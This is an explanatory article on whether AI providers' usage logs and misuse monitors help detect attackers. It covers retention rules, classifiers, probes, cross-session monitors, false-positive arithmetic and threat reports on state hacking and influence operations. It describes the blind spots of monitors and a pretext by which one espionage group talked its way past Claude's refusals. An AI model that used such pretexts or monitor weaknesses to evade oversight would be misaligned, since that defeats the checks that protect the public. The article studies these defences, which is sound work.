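# Do AI Providers' Usage Logs Make Attackers Easier to Detect?

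## What does a hosted AI model record about the people who use it?

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is one that people reach over the internet. Every request passes through the servers of the company that runs the model, known as the provider. The provider usually keeps a usage log of what the user asked, what the model answered and which account the request came from. Nearly all of the log concerns ordinary work and curiosity, but a small part comes from people planning to hurt someone or break into a computer network.

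If a man planning to attack a public building asks a hosted model to help him work out the timing, the company running the model has a dated copy of his questions, which may include his name and payment details. Nobody else would have such a record if he had done his research in a library and planned the rest in a private notebook. Whether the company's copy makes the plot more likely to be discovered depends first on what the company stores and for how long, and then on whether anyone reads it and reports what they find.

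### From the user's device to the log

The man types his question into an app or a browser, which encrypts it and sends it to the provider along with his network address (IP address), which shows roughly where he is. The encryption protects the text only in transit, because the text must be decrypted before the model can work on it. The provider's systems match the request to an account, and an automated screen usually scores the text for signs of misuse. The model then writes its answer, perhaps after searching the web or running code. The provider sends the answer to the man's device and can keep a copy of both the question and the answer.

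OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, gives a fairly full list of what the company collects. It collects account information, including the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also collects the prompts, files, images, audio and video that the user submits. It receives the IP address, the date and time of each request, the operating system and device identifiers from the user's browser or device.

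Models leave more records when they act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google also collects the steps its systems take to complete a task, including the model's "thinking steps", and screen captures from the remote browser that the model operates. Such a log can show what the user accomplished as well as what they asked about. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several tools that run on the customer's own machine, including one for typing commands into a computer. With these tools, the provider receives only what the customer's software sends back to the model.

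These records identify some people much better than others. A paying subscriber leaves payment details, while a visitor who never signs in leaves little beyond an IP address and some facts about the browser. Someone who uses another company's app can be even harder to identify. Such apps reach the model through an API, an interface that lets developers send requests from their own code, so the provider's log records the developer's account rather than the user's. The developer may well have a second log. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes one that is private to the developer's project and on by default in projects created since 26 October 2026.

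The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it on their own computer. Their prompts then stay on that computer, which holds the only traces of use. No provider is involved, so there is no usage log and no account to close. But many companies also rent out open-weight models on their own servers, where they can log use. Even then, the logs may contain little. Google, for example, leaves prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts in its cloud.

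### How long the record lasts

Providers set different rules for different customers. The rules for consumers are mainly in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the Gemini notice. The rules for developers and organisations are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* (an undated page on the Gemini API), OpenAI's and Google Cloud's technical documentation, and OpenAI's and Google's guidance for workplace administrators. The retention periods below apply to content that no safety system has flagged, except where the table mentions suspicion.

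| Service | Default period | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat | The workspace owner can set a period of 90 days or more |
| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for approved customers |
| Anthropic: Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | De-identified data for up to 5 years if the user allows training |
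| Anthropic: Claude for Work | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Incognito chats: up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by agreement |
| Google: Gemini apps, consumer | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours for temporary chats; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| Google: Gemini in Workspace | Set by the administrator | 72 hours in the Gemini app with history off |
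| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | None given |
| Google: Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log unless a prompt looks suspicious, then up to 90 days | Up to 30 days for every prompt and answer on models designated "Advanced AI" |

Anthropic's descriptions of data retention for its API are not quite consistent. Its commercial article describes automatic deletion within 30 days, while its developer documentation states that the company keeps no conversation content by default, except from its most capable models.

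Under default consumer settings, Google keeps chats for 18 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep them indefinitely unless the user deletes them. If an attacker deletes his chats, the providers erase them after about a month, and investigators who arrive later may find nothing. API records are deleted automatically. If someone spent six months planning an attack entirely through OpenAI's API, the records from the early months would normally be gone by the time he acted.

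A flag changes how long a provider may keep data. It is a mark that an automated system puts on a conversation or account for possible misuse, usually based on a classifier, a program that scores text or behaviour for signs of a given kind of misuse. Once a classifier has flagged a chat as breaking Anthropic's rules, the company may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to its business customers. OpenAI gives no fixed term but reserves the right to keep data from banned accounts. It also says that it removes a phone number 30 days after a user deletes an account only if it had not disabled that account for a violation.

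A flag marks a conversation for attention and also exempts it from scheduled deletion. If a classifier misses an attacker, the record of his conversations is therefore more likely to have been deleted by the time the police ask for it.

Employers, as well as the AI provider, can sometimes read employees' conversations with a model on a company account. OpenAI's policy allows administrators of a business account to open an employee's ChatGPT content. Anthropic gives organisations a compliance interface through which they can retrieve transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for six years by default.

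At the other extreme, some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers once it has returned the answer. OpenAI requires prior approval, and Anthropic enables zero data retention one organisation at a time and excludes its consumer plans. Google by default exempts large customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google Cloud from the logging of suspicious prompts. Some features still store data. If a customer lets a model consult Google Search, Google stores the resulting queries for up to three days, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes no way to turn this off.

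Zero-retention contracts also have safety exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts and may keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI retains images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Providers also screen requests as they arrive, but they lose the chance to look back and compare one request with another.

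That loss became a commercial dispute in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, even for customers who had zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, a user might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. In a state-sponsored espionage campaign, each step may look harmless on its own.

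Business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that it had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. In August, OpenAI previewed a way around this problem in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays in storage the customer controls, or is encrypted with keys the customer holds, and automated systems search it for patterns. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

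Anthropic followed with a similar design, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use some Covered Models with zero retention for internal business applications. However, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose list runs to November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default retention period for every model listed.

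These designs suit a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen password. They would protect the public less well if the customer itself were planning the attack, because the customer would receive the details, though OpenAI could still cut the customer off based on the alert alone. The man in the example is unlikely to get zero retention, because providers grant it to organisations they have approved. A private person with an ordinary subscription leaves about the fullest record there is. He might get some of the benefit by using an app whose developer has a zero-retention contract, but OpenAI then makes the developer responsible for making sure users follow the rules.

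### What it means to detect an attacker

The claim that usage logs help "detect" attackers can mean different things. One is that the provider identifies an attacker before he acts. This is the most useful outcome and also the hardest to achieve, because someone has to notice his conversation among a great many others, judge from words alone that he is serious, and intervene in time.

They may mean that the provider interrupts an attack already under way. This is realistic when the attack runs through the model. For example, if a criminal is using an AI agent to break into a network step by step, the provider can close the account partway through. It is much less realistic for an attack on a building, because the attacker has probably stopped using the model by the time he sets out, and closing his account would then not stop him.

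Detection may also mean that investigators reconstruct an attacker's planning after an attack. The police already have a suspect, so they don't have to identify him among all the other users. They can demand the records for his account, provided the log has survived. This can help to convict him and might deter others who expect to leave the same trail, but it comes too late to protect the people he hurt. The use of chat records at trial is therefore weak evidence that the provider could have prevented the attack.

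A model can refuse a request without any of the provider's employees learning of it. The refusal goes back to the user like any other answer, and the user can then rephrase the question or try another service. Conversely, a model may answer a mildly worded question that a classifier flags as suspicious. The flag may be wrong, and it leads to nothing further until a person or another automated system acts on it.

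Google lists several possible responses to misuse of the Gemini API, starting with an email to the user, then usage limits and suspension, and finally permanent closure of the account with a link for appeals. Because all of these are addressed to the user, a banned attacker learns that someone has noticed him, but the ban doesn't alert anyone else.

To alert anyone outside the company, a provider has to make a referral, which means reporting a user to the police or another authority without a legal demand. OpenAI's policy allows, but does not require, the company to share personal data with government authorities to protect public safety, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. The law does require OpenAI and other providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

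The model could refuse the man's requests, a classifier could flag him, and the provider could ban him within an afternoon, all without the people who work in the building knowing.

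## How do providers pick out attackers from ordinary users?

Most of the searching is automatic, because no company could pay people to read every conversation. Software scores the traffic and passes a small part of it to employees, who judge whether an account is dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users planning violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, trained reviewers read the flagged activity in context, and OpenAI closes the account if the reviewers find a serious enough violation. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation.

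### Screening each exchange

OpenAI's automated tools include classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before they answer), hash-matching and blocklists. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and a blocklist is a list of forbidden items. These two tools find only material that someone has already identified. If the man planning to attack a public building describes his plan in his own words, probably only a classifier or a reasoning model will detect it.

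Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company either gives the model instructions on what to look for or trains it further for the task. Each classifier looks for one kind of harm, and several can run at once while the conversation continues. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

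These classifiers process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they have to use little compute per token. In 2025 Anthropic also described more powerful classifiers that work offline to look for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An offline check comes too late to block an answer, but it can still lead to a ban.

Another method takes even less computation because it uses the model's own internal activity. As a model reads a conversation, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on conversations they have already labelled harmful or harmless. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, whereas a separate classifier has to read the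 text again.

In tests on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found probes about as robust as small separate classifiers. Combining the two worked better, apparently because they pick up partly different signals. The researchers trained the probes to rate the start of a conversation as harmless even when the conversation later turned harmful. A fixed collection of jailbreaks is an easier test than a real attacker, who can change approach when a prompt fails.

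### Why single messages mislead

An attacker might ask what time a building closes and which entrance is busiest, but so might a courier or a wheelchair user, and no classifier could distinguish them by those words alone. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless by itself but be part of a longer pattern, within one conversation or across several, that suggests something worse.

Computer crime has the same problem, because harmful projects often consist of ordinary parts. Phishing, for example, uses a fake message to trick someone into giving up a password. It requires a login page and a convincing email, both of which web developers produce every day.

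Other messages look alarming but are innocent. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and these testers have to ask many of the same questions as attackers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging several groups of programming questions related to security or networking. The classifiers also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, and messages about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Anthropic may have fixed those errors in the two years since, but penetration testers' questions still resemble attackers' questions.

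Knowing that someone does legitimate security work may not rule them out as an attacker either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. He claimed that two of the companies he had broken into and extorted had paid him $2,000 and $5,000.

### Following a conversation or an account

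One remedy is to judge each message together with what came before it. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors that reread the conversation as it grows and estimate whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared that approach with several newer ones. It used 582 harmful tasks that Chen's team had split into harmless-looking requests, typically seven per task, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. A language model simulated both an AI agent carrying out the requests and the results of the agent's tools.

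Each monitor gave suspicion scores as the conversation unfolded. Pramod and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that at most 10% of the harmless conversations would trigger an alarm. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, while one given the whole conversation caught 96%. The simplest version of Chen's monitor caught 94%. Context helps a good deal, at least on these artificial conversations. The tasks did not adapt to the monitors, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results here are no evidence of how well the monitors would detect a deliberate adversary.

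The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. The researchers marked the stretch of each conversation from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. Most monitors raised their first alarm inside that stretch in only 14% to 50% of the harmful tasks. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless on their own. A reviewer who opened the conversation at that point might find nothing to justify a ban.

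With most of the models tested, monitors that focused on the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations where the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. They are less clearly errors for a provider trying to find attackers, since someone did ask for something harmful.

Sometimes the attacker is not the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads on the user's behalf. Given one harmful and one harmless case, a monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation ranked them correctly 52% of the time, little better than chance. When the researchers had it judge the agent's actions instead, that rose to 98.5%. Even a correct alarm would lead reviewers to the victim's account, so they would still have to work out who gave the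 harmful instruction.

A monitor that reads only one conversation at a time also cannot follow a user from one conversation to the next. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), describes Anthropic's method for addressing this. The company had just given Claude the ability to operate a computer, and it worried about behaviour that was harmful only in aggregate. A click on a website might be part of a software test, or one of thousands in a scheme to defraud advertisers.

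The method first uses a model to condense each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. The model then uses these summaries, hundreds of which fit into a single prompt, to write a report on the user's overall activity. The report rates the potential harm and cites particular exchanges so that a human reviewer can check the evidence.

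Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-step summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough to do so. Sumers and colleagues give no such figure for the reports on whole accounts, which they say are harder to assess. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although nobody had listed that among the harms to look for. Excluding activity by known testers, however, the worst behaviour it had found in real use was advertising spam on online marketplaces.

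In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much a provider gains by looking across sessions. They built 336 scenarios, each representing one user's history, and ran three detectors on them. They reported recall, the share of harmful users that a detector caught, and precision, the share of its flags that were correct.

| What the detector examined | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
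| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| A running list of what the user had obtained (Magnet) | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from looking at more than one session. Magnet's running list added three percentage points. Experts first break each type of attack into the things an attacker would need. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a website. A model reads the answers the user received in each session and marks each item on the list as present or absent. Once an item is marked present, it stays marked in later sessions. The system flags the user when a set fraction of the items for any one attack has been marked present.

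Magnet checks what users received, so it does not depend on their stated reasons for asking. But it covers only attacks that experts have already broken down, and Isak and Dressman tested it on just two, phishing and making an incendiary device. They also assumed that each attacker used one account and did not try to avoid detection. The marks also never disappear, so a freelance web developer could collect all three phishing items over a couple of years of honest work.

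### Why most flags are wrong

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate screen produces mostly false positives. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers. Its screen catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

The screen flags 900 attackers, or 90% of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, or about 100,000 harmless users, so only about 0.9% of flags are correct. Most flags are wrong because harmless accounts outnumber attackers by about 100,000 to 1. Among flagged accounts the ratio falls to about 111 to 1, which is a great improvement, but anyone who opened one at random would still almost certainly be reading an innocent person's conversations.

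Suppose the provider adds a second automated stage that examines the history of every flagged account. This stage keeps 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged harmless users. Human reviewers then spend ten minutes on each remaining account.

| | First screen only | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
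| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 45% |
| Attackers missed | 100 | 190 |
| Reviewers' time | about 16,800 hours | about 300 hours |

If the provider ran this process every week, it would need about 420 full-time reviewers without the second stage and about eight with it. The second stage would also mean missing another 90 attackers and paying for a model to read about 100,900 account histories. The provider could catch some of those attackers by loosening either stage, but that would produce more false positives.

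The improvement also depends on the second stage using information that the first did not have. If both stages mistake the same penetration testers for attackers, the second will wrongly flag far more than 1% of the harmless accounts passed to it. At 10%, about 10,000 harmless accounts would remain flagged and only 7.5% of the flags would be correct. A second stage that reads an account's whole history is therefore more useful than another classifier that reads the same message.

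On a service of this size, the 10% false alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed would mean flagging 10 million harmless accounts. Magnet's precision of about 95% would be far lower on such a service, because it comes from a test set with similar numbers of harmful and harmless users. If exactly half of the 336 scenarios were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of 168, or 3.6%. At that rate, it would flag about 3.6 million harmless accounts to find 750 attackers. The rate for ordinary users may be lower, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks. Even so, either method would produce too many flags for human reviewers to check directly. Both would be more useful for checking accounts that a stricter screen had already picked out.

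Some defences already work in stages. Isak and Dressman write that the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a small model to read each new message in the context of the conversation so far and pass doubtful cases to a larger classifier.

### From a flag to a ban

Human review comes late because it is the most expensive step. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer examination. Investigators assess the overall risk of the most serious cases using structured criteria, and some of these cases go to the police.

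At Anthropic, reviewers using hierarchical summarization first read the report on the user's activity. If they agree that the activity looks harmful, they read the exchanges the report cites and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because a model prompted to look for harm could pick out the few exchanges that make an innocent user look guilty.

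Both companies also employ investigators who pursue particular attackers. In March 2025 Anthropic described this work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection had missed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team works out what the user was doing and how, tries to identify the user, and bans the accounts involved. It then uses the findings to improve the classifiers and, where relevant, shares the findings with governments and others.

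Some of these cases begin with information from outside the company. Anthropic's investigators get leads from intelligence partners and public sources as well as from their own detection tools. They watch hacker forums and compare outside reports of attacks with activity on Claude. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists user reports and notices from outsiders among the ways the company learns of violations.

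A good tip makes a flag much more reliable. Suppose a security firm gives the provider details of an attack, and these match 50 accounts, one of which belongs to the attacker. The screen from the example above would have a 90% chance of flagging him and only about a 5% chance of flagging even one of the other 49. A flag would now be right about 95% of the time, although the screen itself is no better than before. Usage logs are therefore much more useful for checking a suspicion than for finding an unknown attacker among millions of people. When a provider announces that it has caught someone, this is stronger evidence that logs can find unknown attackers if the first clue came from the logs rather than from outside.

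Outside evidence can also confirm what investigators find in the logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators searched public sources and found online activity that matched tactics one user had described to ChatGPT.

Once investigators have found one account, they look for others that belong to the same person or group. An Anthropic job advertisement mentions linking accounts through "graph-based data". In such a graph, each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that share some detail. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment methods, device fingerprints, authentication tokens and IP addresses could connect accounts. A shared credit card is better evidence than a shared IP address, because hundreds of strangers in a student residence may use the same IP address but are unlikely to use the same card.

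Providers can also spot abusive accounts by looking for ones that behave alike. Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues introduced in December 2024, has a model summarise a large sample of conversations, then groups the summaries by meaning and gives each group a title. In one case, investigators used it to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. They also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

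Clio groups similar conversations into clusters, so it works against spammers who run many accounts. Someone planning one attack alone doesn't form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say the method isn't useful for rare behaviour such as "a single example of extreme misuse". Anthropic also doesn't punish anyone based on a cluster alone, because harmless users can end up in one.

The usual penalty for serious misuse is a ban. OpenAI says it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal.

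Appeals are one of the few public sources of evidence about mistaken bans. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number appealed. This figure is not the false positive rate, because some innocent people never appeal, Anthropic itself decides the appeals, and its bans cover many offences besides planning attacks.

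### Privacy and the depth of the search

A provider can learn more about attackers by keeping more conversations and connecting them. Because it doesn't know in advance who the attackers are, it has to do this to harmless users too. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false positives as both an ethical and a technical matter.

The least intrusive approach is to screen each exchange and then discard it, as OpenAI has done for customers with zero-data-retention contracts. This may miss many harmful users, since judging each session separately missed more than half of them in Isak and Dressman's study.

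When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude in general, it discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts, and a model removes clusters that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the remaining clusters. These protections would also hide a small group of attackers, so Anthropic turns them off for safety work, makes the results traceable to individual accounts and restricts access to a small number of authorised staff. Even summaries made with the protections on may expose private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract it.

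In principle, a provider could store less text and still track a user's history. Magnet needs only its list of marks, which the provider could keep after deleting the conversations that produced it. But the provider would then have a file on every customer, including the web developer with his login forms, recording which components of an attack they had obtained.

Providers can also limit who reads the text. Anthropic says that, by default, its employees cannot read conversations retained under the 30-day rule for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

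OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, goes further by keeping the text from OpenAI's employees even after a flag. Convective, a consultancy, says in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses technologies that could support such systems. They include confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

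Appeals are hard to judge because a reviewer who sees only an alert's category and severity can't tell a penetration tester from an attacker. OpenAI leaves customers to investigate alerts in their own records and share the relevant text if they want to contest a decision.

People with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions have no such arrangement. If a classifier flags one of their conversations, the provider's employees may read it, whether the user is planning an attack or writing a crime novel.

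## What have the logs revealed about state and criminal attackers?

Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which providers describe misuse they have found and stopped. The first appeared in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI described five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models mainly for routine tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI closed their accounts.

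OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year. By October 2025, its total since the first report had passed 40. These counts leave out attackers the company missed. The individual cases are more informative because they describe what a provider could see of an attack and how far the attack had got before anyone stopped it.

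### Hackers who worked through Claude

Anthropic gives each group it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. The best known is GTG-1002, which Anthropic described in November 2025 as a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences, which is also what an honest penetration tester would say.

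That story got the group past Claude's refusals for a while. But an attack of this kind takes many requests, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company noticed it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Ten months later, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to people acting alone. Its September 2026 report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes two of the espionage cases in unusual detail.

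GTG-20006 is a Russian group that spied on governments and armed forces, mainly in Ukraine. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Anthropic could see much more of the campaign than a ministry could learn from finding the intruder on its own network. It identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, scouting and live attacks, including embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It could also see what the group did with stolen material. The hackers spent several days taking apart the software of a drone's vision system, and recovered its list of suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The maker might have discovered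 that someone had copied its files, but it could not have seen the hackers studying them.

The group also used AI to avoid detection. Its agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware. If a product had, Claude helped to find the part that triggered the detection, change it and deploy the new version. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and turned off read receipts so that the owners would not notice someone copying their chats. Using AI made the group harder for its victims to detect, but it also left Anthropic with a record of how the group was hiding.

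Outsiders did find part of the operation. In July 2026 Microsoft reported on one of the methods, which was to break into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and send guests' traffic to the attackers' servers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the group or how long the group had been using Claude.

By then, the group had taken mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It had also stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

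Anthropic came closer to identifying the individuals behind GTG-10007. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, studying computing and communications. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it knew this. Perhaps the student used the same Claude account to prepare for interviews and to hack, so anyone who read its history could have connected the two. The Russian operators seem to have been more careful or luckier. Anthropic's report identifies only one of them, and only by the online handle "JackPoterz".

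The Changsha group did much of its work where no victim could have noticed it. It studied a major security product used to detect intruders, found several previously unreported flaws, and confirmed them in its own lab. Another of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month.

Such flaws are valuable to attackers because the maker hasn't had a chance to fix them. A provider that sees the research could warn the maker before anyone uses the flaw. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but doesn't say whether these makers were among them.

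The group's use of agents probably made its logs easier to interpret. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. An agent can use such notes only if its software sends them to the model, which means they pass through the provider's systems. If a classifier flagged one session, a reviewer might therefore find the plan for the whole campaign.

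The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to detect related activity. Anthropic reports no arrests in either case, and police in most of the victims' countries would have little chance of reaching the operators.

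### A request to polish a report

An attacker can also expose an operation without using the model to carry it out. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this person asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The six-part plan included hostile comments from fake accounts, complaints to politicians from people pretending to be foreign residents, and claims that Takaichi had far-right leanings.

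ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to improve the wording of a status report. The report described a campaign against Takaichi that followed five of the six parts of the plan and appeared to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The refusal therefore did not prevent the campaign, though the record of the refused request made the later report easy to recognise. If OpenAI had banned the user in mid-October, it would have known about the plan but not the operation that followed. A provider that leaves a suspect's account open may learn more, but it risks helping the suspect further. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone there had noticed the user before the second request.

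The status report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found small numbers of posts on several platforms, starting in late October. A phrase that odd is unlikely to appear by coincidence, especially beside memes about the topics in the plan. None of the posts seems to have come from OpenAI's models.

The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on many other operations, which the reports called "cyber special operations". They described more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party, at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators worked on this in the user's province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. One user's editing requests had therefore exposed work by hundreds of other people, who may never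 have used ChatGPT.

Some of the reports helped explain events from two years earlier. One described how operators had used a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to spread a false claim that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead. Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. Another mentioned a website that published dissidents' personal information and called itself a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

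OpenAI could not confirm the user's claims that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements were illegal, and had forged documents from an American county court. The user was writing reports for superiors and so had a reason to exaggerate, and the logs recorded only what the user wrote. But at least one report included poor results. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments.

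The campaign against Takaichi did little visible damage. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. By the user's own account, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. They did this without seeing the plan, so stopping much of the activity did not require the logs. The logs added evidence of who was responsible and what else they were doing. The harassment of dissidents may have been more harmful, since the reports described people who had posted less or stopped altogether. OpenAI banned the user's account.

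### Fake think tanks and journalists

Other influence operators also use chatbots to edit their internal paperwork. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts used to write posts blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI concluded from work reports the operators edited in ChatGPT, and from other evidence, that they were probably a social media team at a private company with provincial government clients.

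One report analysed how Facebook recommends posts and handles complaints. It advised the team to create backup accounts and keep their activity separate, so that Facebook wouldn't notice they were working together. Facebook might have spotted the accounts from their behaviour, but it couldn't have read the report.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more successful operation, the Social Research Center, which posed as a Latin American think tank led by a fictitious woman called Mia Clark. Much of its output attacked Ukraine. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write reports on pay scales and whom to hire and fire. OpenAI inferred that the operators ran the centre, since an ordinary employee or outside observer would have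 had little reason to decide such things.

The centre's staff in Latin America apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they did their research in good faith and that much of what the centre published was their original work. Someone who interviewed the staff or searched the publications for AI-written text might have found nothing wrong.

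The Russian operators' employer was harder to identify. They had asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That is some evidence that they worked for Politology, though people also look up rivals and possible employers.

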